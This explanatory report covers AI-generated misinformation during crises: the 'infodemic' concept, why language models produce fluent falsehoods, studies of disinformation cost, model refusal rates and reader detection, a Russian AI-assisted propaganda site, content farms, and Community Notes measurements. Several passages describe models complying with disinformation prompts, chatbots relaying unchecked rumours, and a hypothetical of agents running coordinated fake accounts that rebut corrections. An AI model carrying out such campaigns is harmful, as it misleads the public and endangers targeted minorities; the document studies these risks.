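# AI-Generated Misinformation in Crises: Anxiety, Hate Speech and Public Disorder

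## What is an infodemic, and how do text generators enter into it?

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading text, images, audio or video made with artificial intelligence. It causes most concern during crises such as disease outbreaks, natural disasters, terrorist attacks and wars, when many people look for news at once and reliable sources have little to publish. Public health officials use the word "infodemic" for too much information during an outbreak or other crisis, some of it false, which makes reliable guidance hard to find. Text generators, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent prose on request at almost no cost. Since 2023 researchers have warned that these systems could make infodemics larger and more harmful. The harms they and others fear include anxiety, riots, distrust of genuine reports and hostility towards minorities.

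### From SARS to COVID-19

The political analyst David Rothkopf coined the word "infodemic" during the outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). He used it to mean a few facts mixed with fear, speculation and rumour, which modern communications amplified and spread worldwide. In *When the Buzz Bites Back*, an article for The Washington Post, Rothkopf (2003) argued that SARS had set off two epidemics, one of a virus and one of information, and that the second had the wider consequences. SARS had killed a little over 500 people at the time, while the Asian Development Bank thought it could cost Asian economies close to $30 billion if it lasted until September.

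Rothkopf's main example came from the Chinese province of Guangdong, where health officials at first refused to acknowledge the outbreak. Rumours spread by text message and pager. People bought white vinegar as a disinfectant, and a bottle that normally cost 50 cents sold for as much as $18 in some places. On 3 January 2003 a local newspaper carried an official denial that there was any reason to panic, which Rothkopf says caused more panic. This is a clear case of an information void, the period after an event when people want facts that no reliable source has yet published. Deleting the rumours would have been a poor remedy, because they were partly right. There was a dangerous new disease. Rothkopf's advice was to give people the facts fully and quickly. He had a commercial interest in the subject, since his company supplied this sort of monitoring to clients in the US defence community.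 He also applied the word "infodemic" to terrorism, the sniper attacks in Washington and even shark sightings.

The word "infodemic" was rarely used before 2020. Simon and Camargo (2024), in *Infodemic*, an encyclopaedia entry on the term, counted 54 items on Google Scholar that contained the word up to the end of 2019, and more than 23,000 between 2019 and 2023. The World Health Organization (WHO) popularised it. On 2 February 2020, with 14,557 confirmed cases of the new coronavirus worldwide, WHO's *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) described a massive infodemic and defined it as "an over-abundance of information – some accurate and some not", which makes it hard for the public to know whom to trust and what advice to follow. On this definition, accurate reports add to the problem too, because they increase the amount of information people have to sort through.

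Within two weeks, the meaning shifted from too much information to false information. In a speech that WHO published as *Munich Security Conference* (2020), its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the world was fighting an infodemic as well as an epidemic, and that fake news spread faster than the virus and was just as dangerous. By the end of the month, Zarocostas (2020) wrote of a global epidemic of misinformation in *How to fight an infodemic*, a report for The Lancet. WHO's topic page *Infodemic* now combines the two senses and lists confusion, risky behaviour, mistrust of health authorities and longer outbreaks as effects. The list is useful as a set of concerns but less useful as part of a definition, because research has to establish whether, and how often, false content has these effects.

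### People are not carriers

Simon and Camargo think the word "infodemic" makes it harder to think clearly. An epidemic has one identifiable cause, a pathogen whose strains scientists can sequence and trace, whereas an infodemic has many independent sources with different aims, so nobody can say where it begins and ordinary news ends. Information also spreads differently, since one publisher can reach a million people directly with a news article. Wide and fast circulation therefore doesn't prove that information spread from person to person.

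Simon and Camargo's most important objection is that people choose what to read, what to believe, what to pass on and to whom, whereas a virus infects them without their consent. They cite a large body of cognitive science to support this. *Going Viral*, an anthropological essay on WHO's metaphors, makes the related point that medicine treats a viral infection as something that happens to a patient, and that the study of infodemics has come to treat beliefs as similarly outside the believer's control.

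Simon and Camargo also dispute the claim that an abundance of information leaves people unsure where to turn. Surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic found that many people had a fairly good idea where to look for reliable information. They also trusted scientists and health organisations, and credited the news media with helping them understand the crisis. Simon and Camargo conclude that claims that a COVID-19 infodemic existed, or caused major problems, deserve scepticism.

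That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. People who say in a survey that they know where to look may still have believed something false that week. Camargo and Simon (2021), in *Are We Really Living in an 'Infodemic'?*, an earlier and plainer version of the critique, limited the finding to the Global North and said the situation was different in Brazil, India and the United States. The pandemic surveys they relied on also came before ChatGPT. Still, the point that readers judge what they read holds, and it matters in practice. Camargo and Simon counted 18 governments that brought in measures against the "infodemic" by decree or emergency law between January and July 2020, some of which could stifle the press. Quarantine looks like the natural response if falsehood infects people, but if they judge what they read, better information from sources they trust may do more. "Infodemic"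 is therefore a reasonable name for too much information of mixed quality at a bad moment, as long as nobody takes it as an explanation of how false content affects people.

### Misinformation, disinformation, hate speech and public disorder

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of those who spread it. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread knowing it is false. *Combating Mis- and Dis-information in Public Health Education* (2026), a resolution by the American Society for Public Health Education (SOPHE), makes nearly the same distinction and judges falsity against the best evidence available at the time. The timing matters in a crisis, when an unsupported claim can be confirmed within hours.

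Some writers reserve "misinformation" for honest mistakes, but AI makes that distinction harder to apply. Bandeira, Gonçalves and colleagues point out in *Viewpoint on the Intersection Among Health Information, Misinformation, and Generative AI Technologies* that a text generator's output may be false because of the user's prompt, the training data or an error by the model, so the text alone is a poor guide to anyone's intent. Someone who asks a chatbot an honest question and posts its wrong answer has spread misinformation without anyone intending to deceive.

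Hate speech is expression that attacks or degrades people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality or another group trait, or that urges others to harm or exclude them. Legal definitions differ between countries. Hate speech only partly overlaps with misinformation, because some of it, such as a slur, makes no factual claim. Misinformation can also turn readers against a whole community without abusive language, as when a report misstates a suspect's religion.

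Public disorder means violence, destruction or intimidation by groups in public, such as riots, arson, looting, and attacks on buildings or the people inside them. An angry but peaceful protest doesn't count, even if a false claim brought people to it. Disorder can also occur during a health emergency. Health Policy Watch's *How to Treat the Disinformation ‘Virus’ Undermining Health and Democracy* describes how members of a community in the Democratic Republic of Congo attacked and burned tents housing Ebola patients at Mongbwalu General Referral Hospital three times in about a week. The article attributes the attacks to both misinformation and mistrust, and mistrust can exist without any rumour.

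### Why fluency is no sign of truth

A text generator writes one word or word fragment at a time. In training, its developers give it an enormous amount of text, have it assign a probability to every possible next fragment, and adjust its internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. To write, the model computes these probabilities for the text so far, adds a likely fragment and repeats. Later training makes the replies more helpful and better behaved, but the basic loop has no step that checks whether a sentence is true. The model reproduces spelling, grammar and the tone of a news bulletin almost perfectly because their patterns recur millions of times, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear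 there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers also asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all correctly formatted and all wrong.

In the first hour after an attack, a chatbot can't work out the attacker's name from patterns in its training data, which was collected months earlier and can't include it. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which helps if there is something reliable to find, but in an information void there may not be. Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers models that can search. They put part of the blame on testing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well are tuning it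 to guess. Newer systems do better than older ones, and Nan (2026) warns in the review *Generative AI and health misinformation* that findings from earlier models may overstate some of the failures of current ones.

Making a text generator more accurate helps prevent only the falsehoods it produces by accident, though. A person who sets out to deceive supplies the falsehood and needs the generator only to write it up. A more capable model will do this better, unless its safeguards block the request.

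### The warning of 2023

In *ChatGPT and the rise of large language models*, De Angelis, Baglivo, Arzilli and colleagues (2023) used the term "AI-driven infodemic" for both accidental and deliberate misinformation from text generators. They submitted the article to *Frontiers in Public Health* in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The team first pointed out that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to follow users' instructions, and that users could easily trick it into writing misinformation despite its restrictions. Its text resembled human writing closely enough that readers would not notice where it came from. It was also fast, so people could produce rapidly growing amounts of health information regardless of their knowledge, skills or intentions, and could tailor posts to particular groups and design them to go viral. The team expected detection to lag behind,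 because tools built to recognise the output of an older model, GPT-2, did badly on ChatGPT's, and the tools that replaced them did badly on GPT-4's. They therefore predicted that AI-made content would "dramatically exacerbate every future health threat that can generate infodemics". They expected the scientific literature to suffer as well, because predatory journals print papers without checking them and early versions of ChatGPT made up references with plausible titles and real journals' names. They proposed that companies release a new model only if others could reliably identify its output as AI-made.

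De Angelis and colleagues presented this forecast as speculation. Nearly all of its steps concern supply, meaning what a text generator can produce and how cheaply. The step from supply to harm has much less support. It rests mainly on COVID-19, when some people took the drug hydroxychloroquine because of false or unproven claims. But De Angelis and colleagues note that popular and influential people had endorsed those claims, and generating more text doesn't provide such endorsements.

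The word "every" makes the prediction easy to test but probably too strong, since one outbreak that AI content did not worsen would refute it. A more modest version is worth taking seriously: in some crises, AI adds enough false content, or makes it persuasive enough, to change what a noticeable number of people feel or do. This version also extends beyond disease to the terrorist attacks Rothkopf had in mind and to natural disasters.

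### From a false post to an act

AI-generated text causes harm in this way only if several things happen in order. Someone produces false content, other people or a platform's ranking system spread it, and people affected by the crisis are exposed to it. The content then changes what they believe or how they feel, and they act on that. Nan's framework goes from production through detection and correction to impact. The finer division above is useful because researchers measure the steps with different tools, and a result about one step does not carry over to the next. For example, a count of fake posts is evidence about production but not about whether the posts caused fear.

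In a hypothetical case, a flood cuts off the tap water in a town called Eastbrook. A man with a grudge against a local hostel for migrant workers asks a text generator for forty posts claiming that the hostel's residents poisoned the reservoir.

Production can fail because the model's safeguards block the request. The AI can also be irrelevant at this link. If the man would otherwise have typed the rumour himself in two minutes, the generator has only saved him some effort.

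If he gets his forty posts, they may go unread on accounts with eleven followers each. It is also possible that a well-known local figure repeats one of them, and then the rest hardly matter.

Now the view counter on that one post reaches 200,000. Most of the viewers live in other countries, some are automated accounts, and many people scrolled past without reading it. Perhaps 3,000 residents of Eastbrook read the claim.

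Many of those 3,000 people dismiss the rumour because the water company had messaged them that morning about silt in the pipes. A few dismiss it but boil their water anyway, because a claim can frighten someone who doesn't quite believe it. One woman shares the rumour to mock it, and it starts to spread again.

Suppose 150 of the 3,000 people who read the post believe the rumour. Most of them buy bottled water or complain to their friends, but ten go to the hostel that night. That is one in 300 readers, a rate that would be hard to detect in a survey, yet ten people are enough to break the hostel's windows. But if a crowd was already gathering there over a dispute that began a year earlier, the rumour may have had little effect beyond changing what people shouted.

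The numbers are made up, but they show why making posts easier to produce need not increase harm. If the man had ordered 4,000 posts instead of forty, Eastbrook would still have had the same residents, with no more time to read posts, and the group at the hostel might have been no larger. If someone the town trusts vouched for the rumour, the group could grow without any extra posts. Harm can also reach residents who never see the rumour, because those who have heard that AI fakes are everywhere may mistake the water company's real message for one.

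## How can text generators flood a channel during a crisis?

The man in Eastbrook could have typed the forty posts he wanted in an afternoon. A text generator makes more difference to someone who wants hundreds of articles, each with its own wording and invented witnesses. In 2023 Bradley Menz, a pharmacist and researcher at Flinders University in Australia, and his colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. In 65 minutes, they generated 102 blog articles containing false claims about vaccines and vaping. According to Medical Xpress' *Medical researchers show AI can easily generate large volumes of health-related disinformation* (2023), the articles totalled more than 17,000 words and included made-up testimonials from patients and clinicians. With other tools, the team made 20 misleading images and, within five minutes, a video of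 a fake health professional spreading false claims about vaccines. The team could have adapted the video into more than 40 languages.

### What the words cost

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared the prices of text generators and human writers. A Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day would cost around $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, one of the two best models in their study, would write the same 300 articles for 30 cents.

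At those rates, the 17,000 words from Flinders would cost between $320 and $510 from the human writers and about three cents from Gemini. Gemini 1.0 Pro is out of date and newer models have other prices, but a model that charged a hundred times as much per word would still produce them for about $3. Williams and colleagues also point out that some small models can run on an ordinary personal computer, which brings the cost close to zero.

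When text generators make writing nearly free, most of the cost of flooding a channel is the labour of publishing the text where people will look. Before text generators, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 people to influence the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. Williams and colleagues report that its output included comments, memes, fake personas and Facebook groups as well as blogs, spread over 470 pages, accounts and groups that people had to set up and run. Even in the Flinders test, an hour of a researcher's time was worth far more than the three cents of text.

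### How often models refuse

Developers train chatbots to decline some harmful requests, which could prevent a flood of misinformation. An early result looked mildly encouraging. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked GPT-3 for false and accurate tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. It met 80 of 102 requests for false tweets and 99 of 101 requests for accurate ones. The 22 failures to produce false tweets were not all refusals in the usual sense, because the researchers counted any output that did not contain the requested disinformation.

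Williams and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 2,200 prompts for a fictional British election campaign. Half were about voting (a changed polling date, for example) and half about 50 members of Parliament. The prompts asked for the opening of a news article, a profile for a social media account, a post about the news or a reply agreeing with the post. The team did not try to persuade the models to comply. Of 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024, only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than a tenth of the prompts on any subject. Across all 13, the refusal rate was 12.4% for prompts about politicians and 6.8% for those about voting. Roughly another fifth of the replies evaded the request without refusing. Most of the evasive and garbled replies came from the five oldest models, so limited ability probably explains them better than safety training does.

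The three cautious models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing persona than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the text targeted women rather than men, or Labour politicians rather than Conservatives. Some of them turned down honest questions about the election. Llama 3 refused less often than Llama 2, which came out nine months earlier.

The low refusal rates are easier to understand given what the prompts asked for. Complaining on social media about a new polling date is reasonable if the date has really changed, and the model has only the user's word that it has. A crisis makes this problem worse. A model asked for an angry post about a poisoned reservoir may have no way to check the claim, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to people living near a reservoir that really had been poisoned. Williams and colleagues see more promise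 in having providers look for patterns of misuse across many requests, and do not claim that models should refuse every prompt in their test. Looking for patterns could work for a chatbot on a company's servers, but a provider can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded.

All of these models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often or less. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, surveyed research up to June 2026 and report that people can still obtain harmful misinformation from models with safeguards. In a test by the firm Logically AI, which Williams and colleagues cite, three image generators accepted more than 85% of prompts for misleading pictures, including some about crime, immigration and civil unrest in Britain.

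### Whether readers notice, and whether they believe it

Easily generated text would be less worrying if people could tell when it was false or written by an AI. Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people, most of them from English-speaking countries, tweets from a pool of 220. GPT-3 had written half of the pool and Twitter users the other half, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false tweets. Participants judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

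Participants did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's tweets from human ones. They mostly assumed that a person had written the tweet, so they recognised 63% of the human tweets but only 37% of GPT-3's. By the end, their confidence that they could spot AI text had dropped from 2.69 to 1.70 on a five-point scale.

Participants were much better at telling true from false. They correctly judged 92% of the false tweets by humans and 89% of the false tweets by GPT-3. This difference is statistically significant but small, and it is the only basis for saying that GPT-3 disinforms people better. GPT-3's advantage was larger when it wrote the truth: participants accepted 84% of its accurate tweets and only 72% of the accurate human ones. On these numbers, a health ministry had more reason to use GPT-3 than a propagandist did. Participants were also taking a quiz in which they knew that some of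 the tweets were false, and they spent 20 seconds or more on a typical one, which is more care than most people take when they scroll through the news after an explosion.

Williams and colleagues found much the same about authorship with newer models and 2,340 British participants. Each participant labelled items as human or AI, half of them from one model and half by human writers. For 9 of the 13 models, participants took the AI's items for human work more than half of the time. Llama 3 did best at 62%, ahead of the human writers. The models did worst with false news about a local election in London, where participants took an average of 44% of the AI items for human work, compared with 53% and 48% in two experiments about a politician. This is relevant to crises because rumours in a crisis are often about one street or one hospital. But the study tested only judgements of authorship, and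 readers can think a real person wrote a post without believing what it says.

For *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) chose 250 typical examples from three collections of COVID-19 misinformation written by people, and summarised the story, purpose and evidence in each. GPT-3 then wrote up each story twice, once as news and once as an ordinary post. Compared with the originals, the 500 new texts had almost no slang. They contained 59% more words that express anxiety, and in the posts these words doubled. Words that express tentativeness rose by half.

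The most common change was extra detail, which the researchers found in 339 of the 500 texts. One original advised people to protect themselves with sunshine and hot drinks. GPT-3 turned it into a report on an invented study by researchers at the University of Southampton. In 66 texts it also mentioned uncertainty, for instance by saying that more research was necessary. Careful writers do this too, and many people have learned to trust it. GPT-3 was occasionally so cautious that it questioned the claim it was supposed to promote, so not every text would have worked as misinformation. Still, people look for names, numbers and a source after an attack, and a generator can add them to a bare rumour in seconds.

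Experiments disagree about how credible readers find AI-written text. Williams and colleagues cite one in which readers found AI-written news at least as credible as human-written news, and another in which they thought AI-written fake news was less accurate than human-written fake news. They also cite work in which messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers were persuasive, but not to a statistically significant degree more so than untailored ones. This result is a reason to worry somewhat less about tailoring, which De Angelis and colleagues listed among their main fears in 2023.

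### A propaganda site before and after

All of these texts came from researchers, but Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real operation. DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence campaign, posed as an American news outlet, with fictional journalists and a professional design. Before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had downloaded nearly everything it had published. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

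Until 20 September, DC Weekly copied articles from other outlets, mainly RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the source's name with its own. On that day the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. The operators carelessly left some of the model's notes in the published text. One of the first new articles included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes described an article as cynical towards NATO or favourable to Republicans, and some contained a score for a source article's importance, presumably to help choose what to rewrite.

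After the switch to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared this with a busy period earlier in the year, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. Articles also mixed more topics, and the average score on a standard measure of this rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site published more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, where Hamas attacked on 7 October. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

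An increase of 2.4 times is modest for a technology that makes articles for a fraction of a cent, probably because DC Weekly had already been getting its articles free by copying them. Its operators lacked suitable material to copy, because only a few fiercely partisan sites had the slant they wanted. With a text generator, they could add that slant to an ordinary Fox News report or a translated Russian one. Rewriting also meant that searching for a sentence from the article would no longer lead to the original.

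To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 American adults. After reading, participants rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim, a measure taken largely from an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The AI-assisted ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the website equally credible. The operators had more than doubled their output, and these results make a large drop in quality unlikely, though they don't prove that the two kinds of article were equally good.

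Most of those articles were padding, however, meant to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper so that readers would believe the occasional story its operators had invented. The operators invented more than a dozen, mainly about corruption in Ukraine. The best known was a false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. People with large followings did much of the spreading, as they had with hydroxychloroquine. AI may have helped the campaign most after it was exposed, when the operators quickly put up several similar sites.

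### From a rumour to a chatbot's answer

DC Weekly could work at its own pace, but a crisis opens an information void within minutes. The void can last for hours while the police, hospitals and reporters establish what happened. Most false articles normally lose out to true ones, but in a void there may be no true ones yet, so even one false article can get all the attention. After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect had created a vacuum in which misinformation could grow.

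AI content passes through three stages in such a crisis, according to *Riot Starter* (2026) by Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. People generate it, news-like sites and automated accounts repackage and amplify it, and chatbots repeat it to users who ask what is going on.

The first stage needn't involve an intention to deceive. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, the FBI published blurry pictures of a suspect, and amateur detectives used AI tools to sharpen them. The tools added details that weren't in the originals, and in some versions the man had a different face and shirt. Other cases are plainly hostile. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in late 2025, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries, which had more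 than 10 million views on social media. Stockwell counts at least 14 crises since Southport in which AI content contributed to confusion, conspiracy theories or harm. The count shows that such content now appears regularly, but it doesn't measure how much difference the content made each time.

At the second stage, some websites use AI to collect whatever is popular on social media and rewrite it as news articles, with little or no checking by a human editor. Stockwell describes Channel3Now, which published false information about the Southport suspect, as one of these sites. Networks of automated accounts can then push the articles to many people at once.

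Suppose the man in Eastbrook posts that hostel residents poisoned the reservoir. A website picks up the rumour because it is getting attention, and the site's text generator produces a tidy report headed "Residents fear reservoir was poisoned". The headline is true in a sense, since one resident says so. Two more sites rewrite that report. There are now three articles and many posts, and none of them mentions that the claim started with one man who had a grudge.

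Then a woman in Eastbrook asks a chatbot whether her water is safe. It searches the web, finds the three articles and summarises them. Stockwell complains that chatbots often do this without disclosing how limited their information is. X's chatbot Grok, for example, misidentified old footage from Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan. The woman gets a calm answer to her question, in her own words, that seems to be supported by several sources. If the water company had published its message about silt an hour earlier, the search might have found that instead.

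In *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, Muzaffer Malkoç, a researcher in Istanbul, calls this appearance of agreement the "synthetic chorus effect". Someone uses AI to surround one false claim with cloned websites, invented patients, fake profiles and videos within hours, so that independent sources seem to confirm one another. People have long done this by hand, but Malkoç thinks it is now faster and affordable for a single person. The proposal still needs testing, and the Eastbrook case suggests that it should also cover unplanned choruses, since three websites that wanted visitors created one there without anyone planning it.

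### Getting paid for attention

Those websites exist to make money from attention. A content farm is a website or account that publishes large amounts of low-quality material, whether or not its owner believes it, to collect advertising revenue or payments from a platform.

Text generators reduce the number of views an article needs to make a profit. Suppose a platform pays ten cents for every thousand views. An article that cost $15 to produce needs 150,000 views to cover its cost, while one that Gemini 1.0 Pro produced for a tenth of a cent needs ten. When articles cost this little, it makes more sense for an owner to publish everything, including three different accounts of who carried out the same attack, and see which ones people click on than to predict which stories will do well. Stockwell fears a race to the bottom in which sensational headlines crowd out legitimate news.

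There is some evidence that money drives false claims in real emergencies. In May 2025 a man drove a car into the crowd at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. Stockwell reports that 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, which seemed to be run to earn revenue from engagement. Most of the speculation still came from other accounts, and inauthentic accounts don't necessarily use AI.

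Williams and colleagues cite a study by Hanley and Durumeric, which found that the number of AI-written articles rose by 474% on disinformation sites and 57% on mainstream sites between January 2022 and May 2023. AI-written news was rare at the beginning of 2022, so the increase in articles was smaller than these percentages may suggest.

More recently the business has moved into video. In May 2026 the BBC reported on dozens of connected Facebook and Instagram accounts that publish AI-generated anti-immigration posts about Britain to large audiences. One page, "Great British People", is presented as coming from Yorkshire, but the person who runs it is in Sri Lanka. A video of an elderly white man crying about his pension had 1.3 million views. Other videos feature reporters who talk about mass immigration and ask viewers whether they miss the old Britain. The BBC traced further accounts to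 the United States, other parts of Europe, Vietnam and the Maldives. According to the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026), the posts portray a country in decline because of immigration and the spread of Islam.

Some makers of AI fakes told the BBC they only wanted followers and money, according to First News' *Do you think you spot AI content easier than your parents do?*. Others gave political reasons. Two who had made videos of burning English cities said they wanted to inform voters about where current trends might lead, and claimed to be in touch with politicians who approved. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, told the BBC that AI fakers buy accounts originally set up in the UK, which makes them look local.

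One maker told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that he earns money through Meta's content monetisation tool, which gives creators a share of advertising income and a bonus for posts that do well. Stockwell told the Bureau that a "shadow influencer" economy had grown up around such payments, in which people choose xenophobic themes because those get the strongest response. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, had worked with the Bureau on a similar case a few months earlier. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2026) describes a network in Sri Lanka that made money from anti-migrant messages for a British audience.

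Much of this material is hard to call misinformation in the strict sense. A crying pensioner who doesn't exist makes no claim that anyone could check, although a fake reporter comes closer. These pages publish all year round, which may be why they matter in a crisis. By then they would already have an audience that expects bad news about migrants, a practised routine for producing it and a reason to be first. The BBC's findings don't establish how many of them switch to breaking news after an attack.

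### Coordinated agents

So far, people have made most of the decisions. The researchers ran the tools at Flinders, and somebody chose the slant at DC Weekly. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what it finds. Several agents could divide a campaign among themselves. Wei and colleagues describe simulations in which malicious agents coordinate their posts and comments over many rounds while other agents try to correct them.

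Parts of an automated campaign already exist outside the laboratory. Williams and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice announcement about a network of automated accounts that the Russian government had organised using generative AI. They also show that a model can write each piece of a campaign separately: the article, the fake person who shares it, the post and the approving reply. Claims about what agents would do in a real crisis with little human direction are forecasts.

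Agents would probably make the biggest difference by reducing the labour of running accounts, which remained expensive after text became cheap to generate. They could keep thousands of accounts going for months with harmless posts about football and the weather, so that the accounts had followers by the time they were needed. Older campaigns were often exposed because many accounts posted the same message, sometimes with a few words swapped. Agents could give each account its own opinions and spelling mistakes. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models whose texts varied more also tended to pass as human more often.

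Agents could also respond to corrections. When the water company in Eastbrook announces that the brown colour is silt, a present-day campaign might keep repeating the poison story until someone rewrites its instructions, but agents could read the announcement and reply within a minute. One account would post about a dog that had fallen ill, another about a cousin at the water company who had heard something different. Residents would then see the correction in the middle of an argument and might conclude that nobody really knew the cause.

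Such a campaign might achieve less than this. A simulation can show that agents can coordinate, but not how the people of Eastbrook would react. Platforms look for networks of fake accounts, and they could spot a thousand accounts that all start posting about one reservoir on the same evening, however well written each post is. The agents would still need someone the town trusts to repeat the claim. They couldn't fake a person whom everybody in Eastbrook has known for years, but they could send a different message to every councillor, shopkeeper and football coach in the area, and only one of them would need to pass it on.

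## How much of the false content in circulation is made by AI?

Nobody knows how much of all false content AI makes, because researchers can count only the falsehoods that someone has caught. In the largest of these counts, AI made or altered between 7% and 20% of the items, depending on the period and what the researchers counted. Real photographs and videos with false captions are much more common. The figures mostly concern images and video, since a false claim from a chatbot looks like any other.

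### What X's users have caught

Much of the evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on X in which users write corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears under the post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X publishes the data, and *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) uses the notes from January 2023 to January 2025 that raters had found helpful. There were 94,343 of these notes on 82,076 posts, in more than 50 languages.

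The researchers identified AI content from the notes rather than the posts themselves, using a language model, Google's Gemma 3, to find notes that mentioned AI-generated text, images, audio or video. At least one such note was attached to 6,024 posts, or 7.33% of the sample. Most of these posts had an image or video. The study's percentages imply that AI accounted for about 9% of the misleading posts with an image and a similar share of those with a video. Only about 760 of the AI posts had neither, less than 1% of the whole sample, and some of those linked to a fake image or video elsewhere.

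AI posts were lighter in tone than the other misleading posts. Almost 19% were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others. Smaller shares were about politics (39% against 47%) and health (4% against 11%). Gemma also graded each post for believability and harm. It gave the lowest believability grade to 77% of the AI posts and 62% of the others, and the lowest harm grade to 38% of the AI posts and 28% of the others.

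Drolsbach and colleagues base their claim that AI misinformation "is perceived as" less believable and less harmful than other misinformation on ratings by a language model. They had told the model that users had flagged every post as misleading, a hint that people don't get if they see a post before the note appears. In a crisis, the worst cases matter more than the averages, and about 5% of both AI and other misinformation got the highest rating for harm.

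Even so, the AI posts attracted more attention. On average, X showed them 40% more often, and they got 17% more reposts and 48% more likes. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with AI. For example, pictures get more reposts than plain text. After a statistical adjustment for topic, tone, media, believability, harm, the account behind the post and the month, AI posts still got 15.9% more reposts and 19.3% more likes than otherwise similar posts, and X showed them 12.3% more often.

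That is a modest advantage, and AI may not be the cause of it. The model leaves out how striking a picture is, for instance. Likes and views are also poor evidence of belief. In the same model, the posts that Gemma rated least believable got more likes and views than the more believable ones, and many people who like an absurd picture probably know it's fake.

### Real pictures with false captions

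A newer dataset, CONVEX, covers only images and videos. To build it, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected every note from January 2021 to January 2026 that described a post as misleading and mentioned an image or video, then retrieved the posts. The dataset contains about 152,000 pairs of a note and a post, 66,135 with an image and 86,131 with a video.

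They sorted the pairs into three categories. Miscaptioned items are real pictures or videos presented as something else, such as footage of an old flood captioned as today's. Edited items are real pictures or videos that someone has digitally altered, and AI-generated items are synthetic.

| Category | Share of misleading images | Share of misleading videos | Virality share, images | Virality share, videos |
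|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 1.56 | 1.25 |

Miscaptioning is the most common form of false content, especially among videos. It takes seconds, costs nothing and needs no skill. It also has an advantage over AI because the footage is real and therefore looks real. Anyone who wants to show a hospital burning tonight can choose from years of footage of earlier hospital fires.

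The AI share of images is well above the 9% implied by Drolsbach and colleagues' figures, partly because CONVEX covers another year. The methods also differ. CONVEX includes notes that raters never found helpful, some of which may be wrong, and it counts a post with two notes twice.

Labelling errors also make the AI share uncertain. Chrysidis and colleagues used keywords and Gemma 3 to assign the categories, then checked 600 pairs by hand. For images, they agreed with 91% of the AI labels, 95% of the edited labels and 92% of the miscaptioned labels. This accuracy is good, but the miscaptioned group is so large that an 8% error rate amounts to nearly 5% of all the images. The true AI share would be about 15% if none of the wrongly labelled images in the edited and miscaptioned groups were AI-generated, and about 21% if all of them were.

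AI content has also grown quickly. CONVEX has 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025, while the volume of edited content stayed fairly stable. The monthly numbers often jumped when a company released a new generator or let people use one for free. Images increased after OpenAI opened DALL-E 3 to the public in August 2024, and again after it added image generation to the free version of ChatGPT in April 2025. Videos increased after OpenAI released Sora 2 and Google released Veo 3.1.

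The obvious explanation for the growth is that people made more fakes once it was easier to make them, but note writers may also have recognised more of them. These releases were widely publicised, which may have prompted note writers to suspect AI where they would previously have missed it. Note writers now also often cite an answer from a chatbot such as Grok as evidence that a picture is synthetic, which they couldn't do in early 2023.

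### How often AI fakes go viral

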